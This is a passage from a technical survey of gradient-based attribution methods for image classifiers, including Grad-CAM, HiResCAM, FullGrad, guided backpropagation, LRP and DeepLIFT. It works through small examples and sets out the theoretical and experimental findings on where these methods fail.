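| Guided integrated gradients | 0.381 | 0.045 | 88.4 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.064 | 12.5 |
| IDGI (weights proportional to squared gradients) | 0.492 | 0.021 | 18.7 |
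| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 1.1 |

Two of the three measures behind the 47-fold average improvement in stability record the absolute change in the map, so a method whose attributions are small and evenly spread scores well automatically. The third measure, shown in the last column, divides that change by the size of the map. On that measure, ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of between 1.4 and 13 on the six ImageNet networks, which is still a clear improvement but much smaller than the 47-fold average.

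The temperature experiments support the same conclusion. Maps kept getting less noisy as $\tau$ rose, but they ranked pixels and located objects best at a $\tau$ of around 3 and did worse above that. At a very high temperature, every pixel gets the same credit, so the map is perfectly smooth but useless. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability don't show that an explanation is faithful.

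ERIG also loses some advantages of integrated gradients. Its attributions still sum to the difference in score, because the weights sum to 1 at every step. But every weight is positive, so even a feature that the model ignores gets some credit, which violates sensitivity (b). ERIG can also hide a negative contribution. For the two-input network at (2, 1), ERIG with a temperature of 3 gives about (0.06, 0.94), while integrated gradients gives (−2, 3). Both pairs sum to 1, but only integrated gradients shows that $x_1$ lowered the score.

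## What changes when gradients are taken at hidden layers?

A pixel gradient accumulates much of its noise as it passes back through every layer of the network. One remedy is to stop the backward pass early. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of small grids, called *channels*, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. These grids still have a spatial layout, and a gradient from the class scores passes through only the final part of the network to reach them.

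*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this layer for class activation mapping, or CAM. It works for networks that average each channel to a single number and turn these numbers into scores with one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for a class then show how much each channel counts, and adding up the channels with these weights gives a map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights with averaged gradients, so the method works for other convolutional networks without retraining. Grad-CAM has six steps:

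1. Run the image through the network and store the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Propagate the logit of the chosen class back to these channels and stop there.
3. Average the gradient over all positions in each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

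For $Z$ positions per channel, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Suppose the last layer has two channels of 2 × 2 values:

| Position | Channel 1: value | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: value | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
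| Top left | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The gradients average 1 in the first channel and −1 in the second, so the weighted sum is the first channel minus the second. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the sum's negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less well.

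### Why the maps are smooth and class-specific

Grad-CAM maps are smooth because they contain so few numbers. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last layer often has a 7 by 7 grid, so interpolation stretches 49 values over 50,176 pixels. A smooth blob is therefore no evidence that the network responds to a broad region. *Does Explainability Transfer?* traces the square blocks visible in many such maps to this grid. It also warns that a coarse blob can easily peak on a large object in the middle of the picture, which inflates Grad-CAM's scores in tests of whether the peak hits the object.

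The maps differ between classes because channels in late layers respond to things like object parts, while those in early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share. The gradient is also less noisy in late layers. If only one linear layer follows, the gradient is that layer's weights, which are the same for every image.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared boxes drawn from Grad-CAM with boxes drawn from plain gradients on the ImageNet localisation task, using the same VGG-16 network for both. When only the network's top guess counted, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients. Misclassified images account for 30.4 points of each figure.

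A coarse map can be enough to find a fault. The same researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. The maps suggested what to check in the data, though they couldn't have proved on their own that the network used gender.

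Grad-CAM's good localisation seems to come mostly from working at a late layer and a coarse scale, rather than from its weighting. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, put four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of the class being explained. Gradient × input and integrated gradients did poorly at the pixels but about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. With heavy enough blurring, the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on the network VGG19.

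Rao and colleagues point out that choosing a late layer also makes the task easier, because the method explains only the layers after it. It doesn't explain how the pixels produced the channel values. A map could show that the lower half of a husky photograph raised the score without showing whether the network responded to the snow's colour or its texture.

Moving to an earlier layer recovers detail but loses much of the benefit of using a deep one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes maps from grids of about 56 by 56 as noisier and less specific to the class, and proposes using the deep layers to guide the shallow ones. Selvaraju and colleagues instead multiply the enlarged map by a fine-grained map from guided backpropagation, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

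### What averaging the gradient hides

The bottom-left position in the table shows a more serious problem than low resolution. Grad-CAM gives it a value of 3, the second highest in the map, even though the first channel's gradient there is −1, so its activation of 4 lowers the score. This happens because Grad-CAM applies the channel's average gradient, which is positive, at every position.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. *HiResCAM* multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

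$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

This is gradient × input with the last convolutional layer as the input. If one linear layer follows, the example comes out as follows:

| Position | HiResCAM before discarding negatives | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Top right | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

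The second column adds up to 6, which is the score minus the final bias. The same holds for every network that ends in one linear layer. The score is $S_c = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b$, so the gradient at each position is the weight $w^k_{ij}$, and HiResCAM's products are exactly the terms the network adds up. A positive value means that the position raised the score. Saturation can't distort these values, because the function from this layer to the score is linear.

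The guarantee matters for fewer networks than this suggests. If a network averages each channel before the linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position in a channel, so averaging the gradient doesn't change it. Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map up to a constant factor. The standard ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet classifiers are built this way, so Draelos and Carin had to alter a ResNet and a DenseNet to make the methods differ. The maps do differ for networks that end in several nonlinear layers, such as VGG-16, but the proof does not apply to those networks.

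### Maps of places a network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a VGG-like classifier. They trained it on ImageNet with the connections from the lower 9 of the last layer's 14 rows fixed at zero, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the score. Its top-five accuracy was still 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the zeroed connections.

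The researchers then made 100 composite pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. They divided the size of the map in the strip by the size of the whole map, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared values. This ratio averaged 22.7% for Grad-CAM and 0.0% for HiResCAM. With 100 AI-generated pictures of stacked animals, the results were 21.6% and 0.0%.

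They also proved that, for a simple untrained network with more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM is positive on average in the unseen half of the image wherever the image isn't black. This is weaker evidence than the result for the trained network, because with random weights the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and discarding the negative values makes the average positive.

Rao and colleagues found the same fault with a different experiment. They gave each photograph in a grid its own classifier, so that the others couldn't influence its score. When they put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, Grad-CAM highlighted both.

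In the blind-strip experiment, HiResCAM's map was zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image was invisible to the network. The remaining 37% could affect the score because each position in the last layer depends on an area of the image much larger than the cell it fills in the interpolated map. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to positions in the last layer but doesn't extend to the pixels underneath them.

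In practice, the correction changes some maps more than others. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. But *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which classifies malicious software from images of its code, found the two methods' maps very similar in its examples.

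Where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differ, people may well prefer the wrong one. Draelos and Carin asked 42 online workers to compare pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the object. For the altered ResNet, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines (31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM), even though HiResCAM showed the terms of that network's score exactly. Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a measure of an explanation's correctness.

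The name "Grad-CAM" has also become less precise. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that several methods published under that name multiply gradients by attention values instead of computing channel weights.

### Adding the gradients at the biases

HiResCAM accounts for the score in terms of one late layer. *FullGrad*, by Srinivas and Fleuret, uses all of them. It starts from the identity in the previous section, by which gradient × input plus each bias times its gradient equals the score of a ReLU network. For the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the terms are:

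| Term | At x = 0.5 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input times its gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bias outside the ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Bias inside the ReLU | −1 | 0 |
| Score | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum is exact and needs no reference input. But at $x = 2$ it assigns all the credit to a constant in the network, so it doesn't show how much the input raised the score.

The bias terms are easier to interpret in a convolutional network, because the network adds the same bias at every position of a channel. Multiplying that bias by the gradient at each position gives a grid that can be displayed as an image. Each value corresponds to a patch of the input image instead of a single pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret see this as an advantage, since a whole bicycle wheel matters much more than any single pixel of the bicycle.

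### Why one map cannot do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret turned to the biases because of their theorem, mentioned in the previous section, about what a map with one number per input feature can represent. It concerns *piecewise linear* functions, which include ReLU networks. Such a function divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region it has the form $w^\top x + b$. The theorem says that no map can, in general, have both of these properties:

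- *Weak dependence*: within a region, the map depends only on $w$ and $b$, and not on where in the region the input lies. The plain gradient has this property, since it equals $w$.
- *Completeness*, in a broader sense than before: some fixed formula recovers the score from the map and the input. With a reference input, the formula must recover the difference between the two scores from both inputs and both maps.

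If completeness means that the attributions themselves add up to the score difference, the conflict arises because the map stays the same throughout a region while the score changes. The theorem is stronger because it also rules out every other formula, such as multiplying the map by the input before adding.

The proof counts numbers. With $n$ features, the function in a region has $n + 1$ parameters, which are $n$ weights and a bias. The map has only $n$ values, so two different functions must share the same map. Any formula that uses only the map and the input then returns the same score for both functions at every input in the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region are the same function, which is a contradiction. (Strictly, the counting step requires the map to change continuously with the parameters. Otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving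 their digits.)

For example, the functions $2x + 1$ and $2x + 5$ both have a gradient of 2, so someone who knows only that the gradient is 2 and the input is 3 can't tell whether the score is 7 or 11.

There are two exceptions. Without biases, the region's function has only $n$ parameters, and multiplying the gradient by the input recovers the score. If the input and the reference lie in the same region, the bias cancels when their scores are subtracted.

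For other ReLU networks, no single map can have both weak dependence and completeness. The plain gradient has only weak dependence, and integrated gradients has only completeness. The theorem doesn't rule out the *full gradient*, because it has a number for each bias as well as one for each input feature. These numbers are constant within a region, and together with the input they give the exact score.

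### Turning the full gradient into a picture

FullGrad combines its thousands of grids into one map because nobody can look at them all at once. It takes the absolute values of gradient × input and of each channel's bias terms, rescales each grid to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the grids together. The map again has one number per pixel, so the theorem applies to it. Rescaling also gives every channel the same maximum, however little it contributed to the score. As noted earlier, the map itself is not complete, although Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as complete.

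FullGrad's combined map looks better than other saliency maps in some respects. Srinivas and Fleuret found that maps from pixel gradients tend to trace outlines and that Grad-CAM covers broad areas without clear edges, while FullGrad fills the object and mostly stays inside it. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the model's output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

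*LibraGrad* (2024) describes FullGrad+, an extension of FullGrad that also adds gradient × input at every hidden layer. This uses more of the network's internal information, but it counts the same contributions repeatedly, because each layer's products and the biases after that layer already account for the score.

FullGrad's performance depends on how one combines the grids. In one test, Srinivas and Fleuret removed pixels from handwritten 8s to turn them into 3s, and measured how far the network's log-odds moved towards 3. FullGrad moved them by 8.3 on average, less than the plain gradient's 11.9. Without the absolute values and the rescaling, it moved them by 12.9, although results varied widely between images. But the version without absolute values did worse in the ImageNet test. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing by the measure that matters for the application, so the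 user has to decide what the map should show before computing it.

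## What happens when the rules for passing gradients backwards are rewritten?

The methods described so far all use true derivatives. Another family replaces the derivative at some layers, usually the ReLUs, with a *modified backward rule* and passes the result on towards the input. The maps tend to look much cleaner than those of the plain gradient. But changing the rule breaks the chain rule, so the result is no longer the derivative of the score, and we need some other reason to believe that it explains the prediction.

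### Three rules for the same ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular unit deep inside an image classifier. Their *deconvolutional network* starts from that unit's activation, sets all others in the layer to zero, and works back to the pixels by repeating three steps:

1. At a max-pooling layer, put each value back at the position that held the maximum on the forward run.
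2. Set negative values to zero.
3. Apply the layer's weights in reverse.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that steps 1 and 3 are the same as in backpropagation, so the two methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward run. The deconvolutional network ignores that input and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. This makes sense for a reconstruction, but a derivative has to be negative wherever a unit lowers the score.

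*Guided backpropagation* blocks the backward signal at a ReLU if either the forward input or the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), after building a classifier without max-pooling. The deconvolutional network relies on positions stored during max-pooling, and without them it produced no recognisable structure for the classifier's higher layers. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without max-pooling. The researchers reasoned that negative signals come from units that lower the activation being visualised.

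The two-input network from the first section shows how much the choice matters. At the input (2, 1), its three units pass back the following:

| Unit | Input to ReLU | Signal from the score | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| h2 | 1 | −2 | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| h3 | −1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
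| Sum | | | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Guided backpropagation gives $x_1$ a positive value although raising $x_1$ lowers the score. The deconvolutional network includes a signal from $h_3$, which was off and so contributed nothing to the score.

Suppose a second class uses the same three units with output weights of 1, −5 and 2. Its score is −2 and its gradient is (−4, 6). Guided backpropagation again gives (1, 1), because it passes a signal back only through $h_1$, which has the same weight for both classes. The deconvolutional network's result changes to (−1, 3), but only because of the inactive unit.

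Shrikumar and colleagues objected that methods which discard negative signals can miss inputs that count against a class. They found a related failure in a network with separate outputs for two DNA patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input, gave TAL1 positive importance for the output that depended only on GATA1.

*RectGrad* is stricter still. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) describe it in *When Explanations Lie* as setting the lowest values of the backward signal to zero, up to a chosen percentile. They used the recommended 98th percentile, which lets only the top 2% through.

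### Recovering the image

Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines of the object. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that these outlines can appear even when the network has learned nothing. People may mistake them for a sign that the network has recognised the object.

Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, with all weights drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian. With enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is chosen. The plain gradient and the deconvolutional network return random noise.

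To see why, consider one small patch $y$ of the image and a random filter $w$. The ReLU is on only if $w^\top y$ is positive, which means that the filter points to the same side as the patch. Among such filters, the components at right angles to $y$ cancel on average, and only the component along $y$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^\top y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

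where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive multipliers only, so the sum is a multiple of the patch. The overlapping patches then add up to the image. (Since the formula depends only on the direction of $y$, faint and strong patches come back with equal strength, so the contrast is only approximately right.) A different class selects different filters, but with enough of them the average hardly changes.

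In the plain gradient, the multipliers are positive and negative equally often, so the patch cancels out too. The deconvolutional network uses filters whether or not they responded to the patch, and their average is zero. With max-pooling, the stored positions mostly belong to filters that did respond, so the deconvolutional network starts to recover the image as well, though never perfectly.

The number of filters needed grows in proportion to $p/\epsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of values in one filter and $\epsilon$ is the accepted error. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has 27 values, so on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes in the whole image, so $p$ is 150,528 for the usual image size. The experiments matched this, as a random convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a photograph of a tabby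 cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

The theorem assumes that weights are independent random numbers, so it doesn't cover trained weights. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters respond only to some patches, such as those with edges, and that guided backpropagation recovers just these patches. This would explain why the method's maps of trained networks leave out much of the background.

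They also needed to explain why the class makes so little difference in a trained VGG-16. They compared the weights of two units in its first fully connected layer, found nearly identical histograms, and concluded that all units in this layer send back almost the same map. The inference is weak because two units can have identical histograms but have their largest weights in different places.

Nie and colleagues' measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. In another test, they changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient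 map a lot but hardly affected the other two.

The panda test is stronger evidence against guided backpropagation than it is for the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that plain gradients fluctuate even between images that look identical and get the same prediction, so a change in the gradient map may not reflect the change of class.

The deconvolutional network is still useful for its original purpose of studying hidden units. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of three test images with a grey square, and a unit's activity fell sharply when the square hid the region highlighted by the visualisation. The visualisations also revealed faults in the first two layers of a leading classifier. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and its stride from 4 to 2, and accuracy improved.

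### Passing the score backwards in shares

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, divides the output score among the input pixels (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*). The output unit starts with a *relevance* equal to its score. Each unit then distributes its relevance among the units that feed into it, until all of it reaches the pixels. The total relevance must stay the same at every layer.

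Bach and colleagues note that this conservation law isn't enough to give a meaningful explanation. For a linear classifier, they wrote down a rule that obeys it and yet gives every input the same sign as the score, so that nothing can ever count against the prediction. Their basic rule instead divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j,$$

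where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$.

In the two-input network at (2, 1), the score of 1 is the sum of 3 from $h_1$, −2 from $h_2$ and 0 from $h_3$, so these are the units' relevances. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so its relevance of 3 becomes (2, 1). They contributed 2 and −1 to $h_2$, so its relevance of −2 becomes (−4, 2). The total is (−2, 3), which equals gradient × input.

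In a ReLU network, layer-wise relevance propagation can give the same result as multiplying the input by the gradient. The denominator for unit $j$ is the input to its ReLU, which equals its activation $a_j$ if the unit is on. The relevance that unit $j$ received from the layer above contains $a_j$ as a factor, so the two cancel. After all the layers, only the input value and the weights along the active paths remain, and the sum of those weight products is the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016. The proof requires that the denominators include the biases and that relevance starts from the logit. It also leaves out $\epsilon$, the small term added to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero.

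The proof also depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues describe the basic rule as backpropagation with $f(z)/z$ in place of the derivative $f'(z)$. For a ReLU the two are equal, either both 0 or both 1. For tanh at $z = 2$, $f(z)/z$ is 0.48 and $f'(z)$ is 0.07, so the methods differ. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same equivalence for ReLU networks by comparing how the two methods divide the terms of a Taylor expansion.

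In a ReLU network, then, the basic rule has all the weaknesses of gradient × input, including noise and zero attributions under saturation. Bach and colleagues also proposed the *αβ-rule*, which separates positive from negative contributions. With $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ and superscripts for the sizes of its positive and negative parts,

$$R_i = \sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h z_{hj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_h z_{hj}^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

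With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this becomes a *positive-only rule*, which Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use.

For the first class of the two-input network, the positive-only rule sends the whole score of 1 to $h_1$, the only unit with a positive contribution. The rule then divides that score two to one between the inputs, giving (0.67, 0.33). The second class has a score of −2, which the rule also sends entirely to $h_1$, giving (−1.33, −0.67). The second map is the first multiplied by −2, even though the two classes depend on the inputs quite differently.

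### Why the last layers can only rescale the map

Sixt and colleagues showed that deep networks tend to behave in this way whenever the backward rule uses only positive shares. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a long product of such matrices. Suppose two units pass their relevance to two units below them according to the matrix

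$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose for simplicity that every layer uses this matrix. Each column of the product shows where the relevance of one top unit ends up:

| Layers | Relevance starting at the first unit | Relevance starting at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

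After four layers, it hardly matters which unit the relevance started from. The proof has a geometric picture. The columns of a non-negative matrix all point into the positive quadrant and span a cone there. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces positive mixtures of these columns, which lie inside the cone. With each further layer the cone narrows, until it is practically a single direction $c$. The product then has *rank one*, meaning that it has the form $c\gamma^\top$, and for any relevance $v$ from the layers above,

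$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

Because the bracket is a single number, the later layers, including the one that distinguishes the classes, can change only the strength and sign of the map. Rescaling the map for display removes the differences in strength.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that approaches a limit, and it excludes limits with a zero column or with two columns at right angles. The networks in these experiments have at most a few dozen layers, so how far the cone narrows has to be measured. The architecture also matters, because fully connected layers mix everything, whereas convolutions with one-pixel filters mix only the channels at each position. With those convolutions, the relevance converges separately at every position.

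To measure the convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, propagated it backwards, and repeated this with other random numbers. At each earlier layer, they computed the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They used 200 ImageNet images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

Every modified rule the paper tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which it counts as a gradient method. The positive-only rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network and RectGrad also converged, although the theorem doesn't cover them because their extra thresholds make the backward pass nonlinear.

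The maps showed the same split. The map for the correct class and the map for a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1 with the converging methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the rest. Maps from the converging methods also barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights of the last layers.

Allowing some negative relevance does not necessarily prevent convergence. The αβ-rule with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ still converged. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. When large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did prevent convergence, the maps became noisy. Much of the clean look of these maps seems to come from the same averaging that removes information about the class.

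Sixt and colleagues suggest that so few people had noticed the problem because most ImageNet photographs contain objects of a single class, so a map that ignores the class still falls on the right object. They add that it is easy to blame the network when a map looks odd.

### How DeepLIFT keeps the class

*DeepLIFT*, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also replaces the derivative, but with a finite difference. The user chooses a reference input and runs the network on it as well as on the actual input. Every unit then has a change $\Delta$ between the two runs. The *multiplier* from unit $x$ to unit $t$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that the method assigns to $x$, divided by $\Delta x$. Multipliers obey the same chain rule as derivatives,

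$$m_{xz} = \sum_y m_{xy}\,m_{yz},$$

so one backward pass gives the multiplier for every input. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a ReLU, the *Rescale* rule uses $\Delta y/\Delta x$, which is the average slope between the reference value and the actual value.

DeepLIFT can assign a contribution to an input even where the gradient is zero, as it is for the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$. With a reference input of 0, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5. The function's two minus signs cancel, so the total multiplier is also 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in $x$ gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole increase in the score. DeepLIFT also avoids the jump in gradient × input attributions for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ at $x = 10$. At $x = 10.01$, with a reference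 of 0, DeepLIFT assigns 0.01 to $x$, while gradient × input assigns 10.01 to $x$ and leaves −10 to the bias.

The Rescale rule can still give no score to an input that matters. When a network computes the smaller of two features as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the rule assigns the whole score to one feature, as integrated gradients did. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the *RevealCancel* rule, which treats the positive and negative changes to the ReLU's input separately. It measures the effect of each change before and after adding the other, then averages the two results. At (1, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input receives 1 from $x_1$ and −3 from $x_2$. The positive change alone would raise the ReLU's output by 1, but it has no effect after the negative change, so it gets the average, 0.5. The negative change gets −0.5 by the same reasoning. Each feature therefore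 gets half the total score of 1.

In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the researchers used each method's attributions to choose up to 20% of the pixels to erase, trying to turn one digit into another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. On DNA sequences, however, applying RevealCancel to every layer made the attributions noisier. The best version used RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers.

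The exchange between positive and negative signals also keeps DeepLIFT from converging. At each weighted sum, a negative weight turns a positive change into a negative one and a negative change into a positive one. The positive signal at one layer therefore depends on both the positive and the negative signals at the layer above. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange, so that positive signals used only positive weights and negative signals used only negative weights. The altered DeepLIFT converged, as the theorem predicts. This is unusually good evidence for a theoretical explanation because the test removes the supposed cause and changes little else.

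DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, and Ancona and colleagues found that it also failed to produce meaningful results for recurrent networks that multiply activations together.

### Different rules for different layers

Researchers who use LRP knew that the positive-only rule is insensitive to the class, and many now use different rules in different layers. They use the basic rule with the stabilising term $\epsilon$ near the output, where the network distinguishes the classes, and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses this combination for classifiers of tissue images, with $\epsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer. Its heatmaps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

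This is a reasonable defence, since the rank-one theorem does not apply to the layers that use the basic rule. Sixt and colleagues tested the combination and found that it only partly helps. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the maps changed when the last layers were changed, but convergence began again as soon as the signal reached the convolutional layers. Changing the class could make whole regions brighter or darker, but not alter which details stood out within a region.

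On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem. This network averages each channel over all positions, so the backward pass sends the same vector to every position. The last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few layers of 3 by 3 filters mix information from most of the image.

Another remedy subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result depend on the class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that both maps have already converged, so the difference between them is tiny before rescaling.

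How much it matters that a map ignores the later layers depends on what the map is used for. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the disease affects the whole brain and local features are enough to predict it. Such a map may be good enough for those scans, but it can't show which animal in a photograph of a cat and a dog led to which score.

### The backward pass as a game

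*Playing the network backward* puts gradients and LRP's αβ-rule into one framework. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game. A token starts at the output and moves back one layer per round. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops the game or lets the token move to one of the units that feed into that unit. Moving along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.

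In the "stopping game", the players stop at units that are off. The weight of a path is the product of the sizes of the network weights along it. The two-input network at (2, 1) has four paths that reach an input:

| Path | Weight of the path | Turn at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Score, h1, x₁ | 1 | First player |
| Score, h1, x₂ | 1 | First player |
| Score, h2, x₁ | 2 | Opponent |
| Score, h2, x₂ | 2 | First player |

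The last path crosses two negative weights, so the turn comes back to the first player. For each input, the first player's total minus the opponent's equals the gradient, which is 1 − 2 = −1 for $x_1$ and 1 + 2 = 3 for $x_2$. The paper proves that this holds for all ReLU networks.

A second game, the "routing game", yields the αβ-rule. Its players choose at random among the units below, with probabilities that depend on a temperature $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are proportional to the contributions, as in LRP, so contributions of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 67% and 33%. At $\tau = 0.5$ they are proportional to the squared contributions, which gives 80% and 20%, so more of the relevance follows the strongest path. Another setting makes the players avoid paths through units whose values would vary a lot if the input were noisy.

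The practical question is whether these settings give better maps. The researchers tested them on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses *attention* weights to decide how much each patch draws on the others. Their method holds the attention weights fixed at the values from the forward run and sends relevance only through the content that the patches exchange. They chose each method's settings on 50 images, by how well the maps located objects, and then tested on 565 others:

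| Method | Attribution on the object (higher is better) | Score as top pixels are removed (lower is better) | Largest change under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP-γ (extra weight on positive contributions) | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
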